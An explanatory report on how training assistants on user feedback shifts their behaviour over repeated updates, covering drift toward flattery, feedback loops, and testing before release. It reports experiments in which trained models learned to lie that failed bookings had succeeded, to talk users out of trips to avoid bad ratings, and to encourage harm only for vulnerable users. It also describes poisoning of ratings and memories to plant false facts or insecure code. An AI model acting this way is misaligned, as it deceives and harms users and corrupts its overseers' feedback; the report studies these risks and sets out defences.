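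Users may also need to review old notes when an assistant gains new abilities. A note that someone stored while using Claude to answer questions can now guide Duet as it works through their email, where a mistake in the note can do more damage.

Release tests can't catch these changes because the agent writes its notes after the company has tested and released the checkpoint. An agent that has learned to assume approval has the same weights and version number as the one that passed the tests. There are also millions of different agents. Shao cites Mark Zuckerberg as saying that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up an agent with Meta's Muse in about six weeks.

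A company can still test a model with sample memories before release. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a simple comparison that gives the model the same question with no user profile, with the user's own profile, and with the profile of a very different person. This can show whether the model becomes more agreeable with any profile or only with the right one. But no set of samples can cover every memory that agents will later write for their users or that attackers might plant.

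Some checks therefore have to happen when the agent writes a note. For example, the software could let the agent add restrictions immediately but require the user's approval before it relaxes one. "Ask before emailing clients" would take effect at once, while "Client emails are routine, no need to ask" would take effect only after the user confirmed it.

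## Estimating how repeated updates shift behaviour

A company that trains on its users' reactions rarely stops after one update. A bias too small to notice in one update can grow over many through a feedback loop. This gradual change is called drift.

### How a small bias grows

Suppose 10% of an assistant's answers flatter the user. Users approve of 6% of the flattering answers and 5% of the others. In each round, the company trains a new version that reproduces answers in proportion to the approvals they received. Out of 10,000 answers, the flattering ones get 60 approvals and the others get 450, so 60 in 510, or 11.8%, of the next version's answers are flattering.

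The growth is easier to follow in odds, the number of flattering answers divided by the number of others. Each round multiplies the odds by 6 ÷ 5, or 1.2:

odds after n rounds = (10 ÷ 90) × 1.2ⁿ

After 10 rounds the odds are 0.69, a share of about 41%. After 20 rounds they are 4.26, or about 81%, even though users' taste for flattery hasn't changed.

Over the same 20 rounds, the overall approval rate rises only from 5.1% to 5.8%. It rises every round, so a team watching it sees slow, steady improvement. An A/B test would need about 24 million answers in each group to reliably detect the first round's gain.

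*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general version of this. When users pick their favourites from a large number of candidates, *t* rounds of retraining on the picks have the same effect as one round of reinforcement learning with the brake β set to 1/*t*. The flattery example follows the same formula if the reward is the logarithm of the approval rate. Twenty gentle updates therefore have the same effect as one update with a very weak brake (β = 1/20).

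### What the example leaves out

The example is too pessimistic in several ways. It assumes that the company trains only on approved answers, whereas most companies mix in other data, such as answers that annotators have checked. If 10% of the answers in this fixed data are flattering, the share of flattery changes as follows:

| Rounds | Approved answers only | 10% fixed data | 50% fixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
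| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 22% | 18% | 12% |
| 10 | 41% | 27% | 12% |
| 20 | 81% | 41% | 12% |
| Long run | 100% | 51% | 12% |

Keeping half of the training data fixed stops the drift from growing almost at once, while fixing a tenth only slows the growth. If the company refreshes the fixed data with recent conversations, those conversations bring the drift into it.

Users might also tire of flattery as it becomes more common, but the evidence is mixed. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* found that participants rated flattering answers higher and said they were 13% more likely to use the flattering model again. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. But participants in *AI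 Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) if anything disliked a chatbot that was more sycophantic than the ordinary one. These results could all be right if people like some flattery but dislike a lot of it. Flattery would then stop increasing at the level users like best, which may still be more than is good for them.

The bias also varies between questions. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) added mistaken beliefs, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", to factual questions. They generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Selecting the best-scoring answer from more candidates made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. If a company's own reward model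 behaved the same way, repeated training would move the rate of agreement on such prompts towards 30–40%, rather than 100%.

Shapira and colleagues also show that one update barely changes an answer the model is nearly certain about. Over many rounds, though, this certainty only delays the shift in behaviour. In the example, flattery rises from 0.1% to 3.7% of answers after 20 rounds.

They conjecture that people rating answers to their own questions will favour agreement more than independent annotators do, because someone whose question contains a mistake often believes it. Nobody has tested this yet.

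To stop the growth, they propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to keep agreement from rising, which in the flattery example would be log 1.2, or about 0.18. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but they haven't trained a model with it. The method also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a model trained against a detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

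### Small models trained every night

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated up to a year of nightly training in each of 127 runs. Most used Qwen3-0.6B, a language model small enough for a phone. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop where it had to find and buy a product that matched a request. A simulated customer reacted to each attempt, and a judge chose which attempts to learn from. Overnight, the software trained a small add-on to the model on these attempts and on recent ones chosen on earlier days. Regular tests on 50 other tasks scored the model from 0 to 100.

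The first experiment compared different judges, with up to five runs each:

| What decided which attempts became lessons | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 |
| The customer's verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model's own judgement | 27 |
| The model's own judgement after hearing the customer | 23 |
| No training | 14 |

The models that judged themselves improved quickly and then declined. By day 7 they averaged 55 without the customer's words and 45 with them, but all nine runs had fallen by day 14. Kongsilp then followed five new year-long runs of the model that received the customer's words. Their average peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5, with three runs at 0. A run that learned from the true outcome ended the year at 61. Four different add-on designs showed the same decline.

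Kongsilp next had a separate model, which stayed fixed during each run, judge attempts from the customer's reaction. In the first version, customers reacted plainly, and runs averaged 40 on day 14. In the second, customers reacted more like people, and three of the five runs fell to between 0 and 3 after a single night. In each of those three, the agent had learned from one to three attempts in which it politely gave up and which the judge scored as successes. In one such attempt, the customer wanted loafers in size 6.5 and the agent bought nothing, but the customer thanked it warmly for trying and the judge gave it the top score.

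A third version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. It classified only 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, down from 15.8%. Four of its five runs scored 53–60 on day 14, and the fifth collapsed after learning from one give-up. But the four runs then fell to 9–22 by day 60, even though no more than 10% of any run's lessons were failures. They had only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for runs that learned from the true outcome. The shortage of lessons may not fully explain the decline, because some earlier runs learned from even fewer and kept their gains for two weeks.

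Across the 97 two-week WebShop runs that learned anything, the share of failed attempts among the lessons correlated at −0.81 with the final score. Part of this correlation is circular, as Kongsilp points out, because a model that has collapsed produces only failures to learn from. The first night is a fairer test, since every run starts at about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a separate judge, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended with scores of 0–3. Among the other 13, the only run that ended below 28 never learned anything.

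These customers knew whether they had got the right product, but Kongsilp also used τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the simulated customer can't see the database that records what the agent did. The judge read the customers' thanks correctly, yet 80% of the lessons were failures that the customer had thanked the agent for. Over 30 days, the success rate of a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, fell from 23% to 4%.

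Even when the same model learned only from true successes, its success rate still fell from 23% to 13%. About three-quarters of the lessons came from airline tasks. The model improved on those tasks but got worse at retail and telecom. With three runs of each kind, the gap between 4% and 13% could be chance.

The study has a single author, and all its users were simulated. Kongsilp wrote the WebShop customers, and the third judge's instructions included an example almost identical to the case of giving up that the second judge had misjudged. The models were very small by current standards, and a larger model may judge itself more accurately. The skill was also narrow, since the model bought something on only 19% of exam tasks before training and mainly learned to complete purchases. "Collapse" therefore mostly means that it stopped buying. The runs that learned from the true outcome also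 differed from the others in having no second attempts at failed tasks.

The result is still a useful warning about unattended training. No run mixed in a fixed set of good examples, so the study can't show how much that would have helped.

### When an assistant changes its own evidence

Kongsilp's simulated customers followed the same rules throughout each experiment, but real users adapt to an assistant, and this changes the data for the next update.

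*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

An assistant can do the same. Suppose a support assistant predicts each customer's risk of giving up and makes less effort for those at high risk. Without any prediction, 20% would give up, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point of real risk:

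share who give up = 20% + ½ × predicted risk

When the assistant predicts that 20% of customers will give up and leave without help, the prediction causes 30% to do so. After retraining on that result, the assistant predicts 30%, and 35% give up. Eventually it accurately predicts that 40% will give up, which is twice the rate it first predicted.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model like this performatively stable, because retraining on the data it produces no longer changes it. A company therefore can't treat steady measurements as proof that a feedback loop is harmless. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a stable model if people's behaviour responds weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain conditions. Otherwise it may never settle, and in one of their examples the prediction flips between 0 and 1 forever.

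Auto-induced distributional shift, a broader idea from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), occurs when an algorithm's behaviour changes the distribution of its own inputs. The algorithm may change who uses the system or what a given user wants. Similarly, Composer's falling edit rate left Cursor with fewer edits to learn from.

For example, suppose an assistant has 1,000 equally active users. Half enjoy flattery and approve of 8% of answers, and the other half want blunt criticism and approve of 2%, for an average of 5%. If 200 of the users who want criticism leave, the average rises to 5.75%, although no answer has improved and no one has changed their mind.

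Training a system only on immediate reactions does not reward it for driving people away, but Krueger and colleagues found that an extra layer of selection can. In their simulations, they trained several models in parallel and regularly replaced the worst with copies of the best. This favoured models that made their future inputs easier to predict, and in a simulated news recommender it sped up changes in users' interests. A company that keeps whichever version has the best figures after a month is making a similar selection. They also tried moving the models between groups of users so that none could benefit from its own influence, which worked in simple tests but not in the recommender.

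Preference change is the hardest case to judge, because the users who remain may be sincerely satisfied. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by making the reward for an action depend on the person's current state of mind, which the system's actions can change. In the paper's example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction could learn that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would then be content with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

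Training on her original wishes avoids this but can keep people in views they would otherwise outgrow. A therapy chatbot trained on a client's first preferences might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Every rule either permitted influence that seems wrong or made the system too cautious to be of much use.

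*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models repeated training when users' preferences also change. In the model, users' tastes move towards whatever the system produces most. If a company trains only on the answers users pick, a type of answer with a large enough early lead takes over completely, and users come to prefer it. Two companies with slightly different first versions could therefore end up with very different assistants, each popular with its own users. If the training also includes enough fixed data, the system reaches the same balance wherever it starts.

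Some experiments suggest that assistants change what people want. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They made that choice immediately after the conversation, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasted.

### Separating changes in the model from changes in its users

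If approvals rise over a year, the answers may have improved, or the users may have changed. A company can measure the model's effect by running every version on the same saved prompts and having the same judge score the answers. Any difference in scores then comes from the model, though the saved prompts gradually become less typical of what people ask.

To measure how much of a shift in behaviour comes from users, the company has to keep the model the same. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google did this for search advertisements. Google gave two random groups different versions for a long period, then gave both the same version. Any remaining difference had to come from what the groups had become used to. To get results during the trial, Google also showed the new version to a different random sample of the other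 users each day and compared them with people who had been seeing it for weeks.

Applied to an assistant, the two methods fill in a table like this one, where the approval rates are invented:

| | Users accustomed to version A | Users accustomed to version B |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups now get A | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| Both groups now get B | 5.3% | 5.9% |

For users accustomed to A, switching to B raises approval by 0.3 points, which is the effect of the model. Among users given B, approval is 0.6 points higher for those accustomed to B than for those accustomed to A, which is the effect of the change in users. Someone running an ordinary A/B test at the end of the period would compare 5.0% with 5.9% and attribute the whole 0.9-point difference to the model.

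The effects can be large enough to change a business decision. Hohnhold and colleagues found that the quality of the advertisements people had seen changed how willing they were to click on later ones, and Google then cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. The studies typically lasted about three months, far longer than Cursor kept a version of Composer.

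An assistant's memory can make users look as if they have changed when only their stored notes have, so the company should repeat the comparison with memory switched off for a random part of each group. People who dislike a version may also leave before the final measurement, so the company needs to count those who leave and compare the groups' initial answers to a question about their preferences.

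People's tastes also change for reasons unrelated to the assistant. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a model on users' past choices to predict how a new recommender would change their preferences before its release. They compared this with how the same people's preferences would change under random recommendations. The method worked well in a simulation, but an assistant has no obvious equivalent of a random recommendation. A group that keeps an older version, or uses the assistant less, is a more practical comparison.

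Without randomly assigned groups, even a large dataset leaves the cause uncertain. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) used a year of WildChat messages to test whether ChatGPT was narrowing its users' ideas. On moral, political and religious subjects, the range of ideas shrank over time in messages to GPT-4 but grew in messages to GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards each of the three times the site switched to a newer model version. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed the same way, but only two were statistically significant.

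This fits a feedback loop in which models learn people's opinions and reinforce them. But something else may have changed at the same time, such as the tasks people used the site for. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and suggest that companies with their own chatbots run randomised trials. A company could do this at its next release by keeping a random group of users on the old version for several months and comparing what the two groups write.

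## Checking for vulnerable users and manipulated feedback

Comparing randomly chosen groups shows an update's average effect on users, which can hide what happens to a few of them. An assistant trained on feedback may learn to exploit a few easily influenced users while serving everyone else well. A few users may also give dishonest feedback to change what the assistant tells everyone.

### Training on thumbs from users who reward harm

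Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on thumbs from simulated users. Other language models played the users. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the current version, trained it with KTO on those that had earned a thumbs up or down, and started again with the new version. They stopped when the ratings levelled off. They did this in four settings where they expected trouble:

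| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs | Encourage it, sometimes with advice on how |
| Booking a trip | A successful booking, or at least no mention of an error | Claim success, discourage the trip, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
| Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | The pleasant experience they had if they tried it | Leave out the drawbacks so that more users would try it |
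| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Before training, the model behaved acceptably in most of these conversations. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In the booking setting, the model's attempts failed with an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs down when the model admitted the error and a thumbs up when it lied about it.

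In Williams and colleagues' first therapy experiment, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers, which is unrealistic. They repeated the experiment with a mixed population in which most users rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harm, it learned to do so with those users while giving the others appropriate advice.

### How the model told users apart

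Each therapy conversation began with a description of the user written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the vulnerable group, these descriptions implied that the person was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. For the others, they implied that the person made their own decisions. The trained model could give opposite advice to two users whose descriptions were otherwise almost identical. The result also held when the groups differed in ways other than gullibility.

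Training favours giving harmful encouragement only to vulnerable users because this raises approval. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and approve only of harmful encouragement, while the rest approve only of good advice. If the model gives everyone good advice, 98% of users approve. If it gives everyone harmful encouragement, only 2% do. If it learns to tell the groups apart and gives each what it approves of, everyone approves, so training can still gain two percentage points over giving everyone good advice.

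How much it gains depends on how clearly something in the conversation marks the vulnerable users. If a lost thumb costs as much as an extra one earns, encouraging users who show a particular cue pays off when

share of vulnerable users × how many times as common the cue is among them > share of other users

With 2% of users vulnerable, the cue has to be more than 49 times as common among them as among the rest. Claude wrote the descriptions to fit each group, so the cue in the experiment was probably close to perfect. Real conversations contain weaker cues, but a model can combine them. Two independent cues that are each eight times as common among vulnerable users would be enough, since the combination is 64 times as common.

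Memory makes such cues easier to find because it gathers facts from many conversations in one place. Models respond to this information even without being trained to exploit it. In tests of 14 models, *From Preference Data to Personalization* found that placing a user's profile directly before their question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points.

### Why standard tests missed the change

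Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on users who rewarded harm. In the therapy setting, when only 2% of users rewarded harm, the trained model's scores no longer differed from the original model's. The tests use general prompts, without the temptations or user descriptions that trigger the harmful behaviour.

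Reading a random sample of real conversations may not help much either. If 2% of users are vulnerable and, independently, 1% of conversations concern a harmful temptation, only 1 conversation in 5,000 could show the behaviour. Testers would have to read about 15,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one such conversation.

A better test is to compare answers to the same request under different user profiles, as in the test with sample memories. If the advice becomes worse for someone who seems lonely or dependent, the testers have found the problem directly. They still need to guess which user descriptions matter, so they should draw some from the training conversations. Williams and colleagues found that an AI judge could recognise overt harm in such conversations but often missed subtler behaviour in the booking and advice settings. Outside evaluators usually can't check these conversations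 because they don't have the training data.

Newer tests measure manipulation directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with people in the US, the UK and India on public policy, finance and health. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and, separately, whether people's beliefs and decisions change. This covers some of what sycophancy and toxicity tests miss. But if 2% of people are vulnerable, an experiment with 500 ordinary participants would include only about ten of them, so a company also has to recruit vulnerable people deliberately, with suitable protection, or simulate them.

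When Williams and colleagues let a model trained in the therapy setting reason privately before it answered, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Checking the reasoning only for hostile intentions would therefore have missed most of the problem.

### Safety data and AI judges

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix examples from public safety datasets into every round of training. Even at 75% of the data, these examples reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. Fixed data worked much better in the simple flattery example, but there it covered the same kind of answer as the feedback. A model trained on general safety examples may learn to behave well on general prompts but still behave badly with certain users. The safety data also improved the models' scores on the public tests, so a company relying on those tests could have wrongly concluded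 that the remedy had worked.

The other remedy was to have GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried a plain instruction, a set of written principles and a five-point harm scale with a strict limit. They also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every setting.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. This was worse in one respect, because travellers eventually discover that a ticket doesn't exist but may never suspect that the model discouraged their trip to avoid a bad rating.

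In the therapy and political settings, the same type of judge could recognise much of the harm in the final model's answers. Training used only conversations that the judge had passed, but some were borderline, and the model went further in the same direction. A company that filters its feedback therefore needs to inspect the trained model as well as the data that passed the filter.

### Objections to the experiment

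The most obvious objection is that simulated users gave all the ratings. The researchers also chose settings where they expected harm, and they describe the feedback in the advice setting as unrealistic. They reply that the result would hold if only a small minority of real users behaved like the simulated ones, and that repeatedly releasing such models to real people would be expensive and possibly unethical. They also cite another group's study, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real people checking their answers.

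This reply makes a convincing case that such users exist, but a weaker one that a model could find them, because the simulated users came with unusually clear descriptions. The experiment also made thumbs ratings the main reward, whereas Meta's training on heart reactions rewarded helpfulness and safety too, which should reduce the reward for extreme behaviour.

Another objection is that an 8-billion-parameter model may be easier to corrupt than a commercial one. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, despite spending less effort on tuning their training, but those models are also small by current standards. A stronger model might resist harmful requests better, but it could also recognise vulnerable users from weaker cues, so the experiment doesn't show whether the problem gets better or worse with size.

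### What real users reward

Later studies with real people support the assumption that some users reward answers that are bad for them. The published version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2026) adds a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. Across all three, people rated flattering answers about 9–15% higher in quality. The results held after the researchers accounted for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, so this preference isn't confined to an unusual minority. The other answers disapproved of what the person had done, so part of the gap may reflect a dislike of criticism.

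An ordinary assistant is a more useful comparison. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4 mini: an ordinary version with no special instructions, one that put accuracy before agreement, and two that flattered the user to different degrees. The accurate version scored 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary one, and also scored lower for trust and respect. In separate tests where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accurate version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary one.

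The two flattering versions scored no higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users' stated opinions on 72–80% of test questions. This suggests users' ratings would discourage a company from making its assistant more candid, but wouldn't necessarily push it towards more flattery. Naveed and Fain changed the assistant's tone along with its willingness to disagree, so an accurate version with a warmer tone might have scored better.

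The appeal of flattery can last for weeks. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 1,364 people were assigned to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant, for three weeks. The sycophantic group consistently found their conversations more helpful, but by the end they were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). A thumbs up after each conversation would have reflected how helpful people found the assistant, but not this difference in social satisfaction.

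Outside these experiments, the preference for agreement is weaker and depends on the subject. *From Preference Data to Personalization* compared preferred and rejected answers in three public datasets. In Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two models' answers, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 28.4% of the time and the less agreeable one 19.8% of the time, and the rest were ties. Much of this preference was harmless, because people also favoured agreement when they were right.

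When users made a moral or interpersonal claim that the AI grader judged wrong, the gap in Chatbot Arena grew from 8.6 to 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by recruited annotators in five countries, the gap for such claims was −2.3 points, so the annotators slightly preferred less agreement. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people favour agreement more when judging answers to their own questions than independent annotators do, but the difference could also arise because the datasets contain different questions and answers. A company can look for the same pattern in its own ratings and give less weight to ratings from the types of conversation where users reward agreement with a mistake.

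Users also disagree about whether flattery harms them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that about 9.5% of online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy included serious concerns, such as the assistant validating harmful thoughts. Other users valued being validated, and some believed it had improved their mental health.

### Conversations that may weaken users' judgement

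In the largest study of real conversations, from Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues applied the classifier from their study of thumbs ratings to 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. In its summary, Anthropic estimates that severe cases occur in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 for personal decisions. An assistant with 10 million similar conversations a day would have about 7,700 severe cases of distorted beliefs daily.

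About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of an acute crisis. The more vulnerable the user seemed, the more likely and severe the problems were. The problems were most common in conversations about relationships and almost absent from those about software development.

The comparison of thumbs ratings showed that users also tend to rate these conversations highly. Training on those ratings could therefore produce more of them, but this doesn't show that Claude had learned to target vulnerable people. In most cases, users asked Claude for a verdict or a ready-made message, and Claude provided it. The study also measured only the potential for harm, because one conversation rarely shows what happened afterwards.

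Such conversations became more common in Claude's rated data between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma, McCain and colleagues couldn't determine why. One possible reason is that better models make fewer basic mistakes, so users complain less about failed tasks and emotional conversations make up a larger share of the ratings. A company that trains on ratings could then learn more from vulnerable users even if their number stayed the same.

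Anthropic says its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. Tracking individual users over time would help, but the company would then have to store sensitive judgements about who is lonely, dependent or in crisis. If the model received those judgements as context, they could also help it exploit someone. The company could reduce that risk by keeping the judgements out of training and memory and using them only to compare results by user group.

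### Deliberately false feedback

Feedback poisoning means giving feedback in order to plant a behaviour in a system. Someone might want an assistant to recommend a product, repeat a political claim or write insecure code. Others do it for fun, as users did with Microsoft's Tay chatbot.

Poisoning takes different forms depending on what the company learns from:

- **Ratings:** one person rates many answers dishonestly, or a group does so together.
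- **Corrections:** a user insists that a right answer is wrong. If the company trains on a rewritten answer, the false claim goes into the training data.
- **Memories:** a web page, email or shared document contains text that an agent mistakes for a lasting instruction and stores. The harm needs no training and usually affects one user, but it can reach a whole team through a shared memory or skill file.

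Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that a user with an ordinary account could plant false information for everyone through prompts and votes, even though users can only rate what the model has written. They trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 ratings, of which 200 were poisoned. On two-choice questions about made-up creatures, the share of false answers rose from 5% to as much as 65%. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a routine check of its abilities would not have revealed the attack.

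The number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 honest ones, the model chose false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% before training. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned ratings all shift the model in the same direction, while most honest ratings concern other things and don't counteract that shift.

The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. False facts rarely appeared until there were thousands of poisoned ratings, and when half of a set of 10,000 ratings was poisoned, only 16% of answers repeated the falsehood. Insecure code was easier to plant, appearing in 60% of open-ended answers after training with 200 poisoned ratings. The model could already write both the safe and unsafe versions of the code, so training only had to make the unsafe version more likely. With direct preference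 optimisation instead of KTO, the reported effects on made-up facts were only 11% for two-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones.

These experiments also put every poisoned rating into the training set and tested no defences. A company that trains on a random 1% of its ratings would use about one of the 100 poisoned ratings. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites theoretical work suggesting that an attacker may need to add many false preferences to mislead this kind of training. The risk to a commercial assistant is therefore uncertain, but a company can't assume that millions of honest ratings will cancel out a few hundred false ones.

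### Defences and their costs

Suppose a company has 100,000 ratings, including 100 false ones that all come from one new account. The table shows what different defences would do:

| Defence | False ratings that remain | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Use at most 5 ratings per account | 5 | Frequent raters lose most of their influence |
| Use a random tenth of all ratings | About 10 | The company discards 90% of its honest feedback |
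| Give new accounts half weight | 100, with the effect of 50 | New users count for less |
| Remove unusual ratings | About 91 | The company loses about 5,000 honest ratings |

The limit per account works best against one person but fails against a group, since 20 accounts could supply all 100 ratings. Linking accounts through payment details or devices makes this harder but reduces users' privacy. Developers can also weight ratings by how often a user agrees with others, but this would give too little weight to experts who spot a common mistake and groups whose needs differ from the majority's.

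The last row uses results from *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which tested statistical detectors on poisoned preferences for an image generator. When the detectors wrongly flagged 5% of honest examples, they caught at most 8.6% of the poisoned ones. Detectors for text might do better, especially if they also examine accounts and timing. The paper also notes that most robust training methods assume bad feedback is random noise, whereas an attacker chooses feedback that pushes consistently in one direction.

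The company could hold the flagged ratings for review instead of discarding them. At two minutes each, checking about 5,000 ratings would take around 170 hours and find about nine false ones. It makes more sense to start with the ratings that could do the most damage, such as those that favour a factual claim, a named product or a piece of code. Reviewers can check facts against reliable sources and run a security scanner on code before either becomes a positive example. Holding all feedback for a few days also gives the company time to notice a coordinated campaign, though this rules out an update cycle as fast as Cursor's.

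None of the account checks would protect vulnerable users from their own ratings. Someone who thanks an assistant for encouraging a harmful plan is a real person giving an honest opinion, perhaps from a long-standing account that the company trusts. The company can keep that rating out of the positive examples only by checking the answer itself, and the booking experiment shows that even this can miss subtle harm.

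Corrections need similar checks. Before training on a fact that a user claims, the company can compare it with independent sources. If the sources disagree, it can keep the claim only in that user's memory, marked as disputed. The software should record whether each memory came from the user or from something the agent read. It can let the agent use an email's contents for the task at hand but require the user's approval before any instruction in the email becomes a lasting rule. However, people who see too many approval requests start to accept them without reading.

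## Testing an update before release

After checking the feedback, a company has to test the model trained on it, preferably before wide release. ChatGPT's April 2025 update did well in most of its tests, but OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after finishing the release.

### The checks in order

In its account of that update, OpenAI described the checks it used at the time. The table lists them in order, followed by staged release, in which a company gives a new version to more users step by step.

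| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss | Its power over the April 2025 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test sets | Lost abilities and known faults | Any fault that nobody wrote a test for | Helped to choose the candidates |
| Expert use | Odd behaviour that nobody thought to measure | Rare faults, and faults the testers don't mind | Advisory |
| Safety tests | Help with dangerous requests, bad answers in a crisis | Harm to ordinary users from ordinary requests | Could block the launch |
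| Small A/B test | Changes in how users rate and use the product | Rare harm, and harm that users like | Decided the launch |
| Staged release | Problems that appear only at scale | Slow harm, and anything nobody is looking for | Very little, since the release took about a day |

A fixed test set gives every version the same saved prompts. OpenAI's sets covered maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. These tests are easy to repeat, but they become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that by August 2025, recent models scored so close to perfect on the standard test of forbidden requests that it no longer showed small changes in safety. The company had therefore built a harder set, modelled on real conversations.

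Testers can also run a test incorrectly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Nineteen days later, it corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a health test, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. The correction appears in the change log of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

Expert use is a less formal test in which experienced staff talk to the new version and judge whether it feels helpful and respectful. OpenAI calls this a "vibe check". If ten testers have 50 conversations each, between them they are almost certain to encounter a fault that appears in 1 conversation in 100, but they have a 95% chance of never encountering one that appears in 1 in 10,000.

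OpenAI's safety tests in April 2025 focused mostly on malicious users, though they also covered subjects such as suicide and health. For its most capable models, the company also tested for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and had people try to make the model misbehave (red teaming). It also measured hallucination (invented facts) and deception, but used the results more to track progress than to block a launch.

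A staged release can be meant to protect people who don't use the product. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI first limited the model to businesses so that those businesses could fix security weaknesses the model might help others find.

### How the April 2025 update passed

OpenAI had given GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, five major updates since May 2024. For each one, the company tested many small changes separately, combined them in one model and then evaluated the result. The April update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

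In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. This may have made the model sycophantic.

OpenAI didn't give the weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the old reward scores a frank answer 0.10 higher than a flattering one. The thumbs reward narrows that gap by 0.06, and the memory and data changes narrow it by 0.03 each. Any one change leaves the frank answer ahead, so a team that tested them separately would approve all three. Together they shift the scores by 0.12, which puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.02.

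Removing any one of the three would make the frank answer rank first again, so calling one of them the cause would be misleading, although the thumbs reward contributed most. This may explain why accounts of the real update differ. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that OpenAI's teams found a single cause, which was that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

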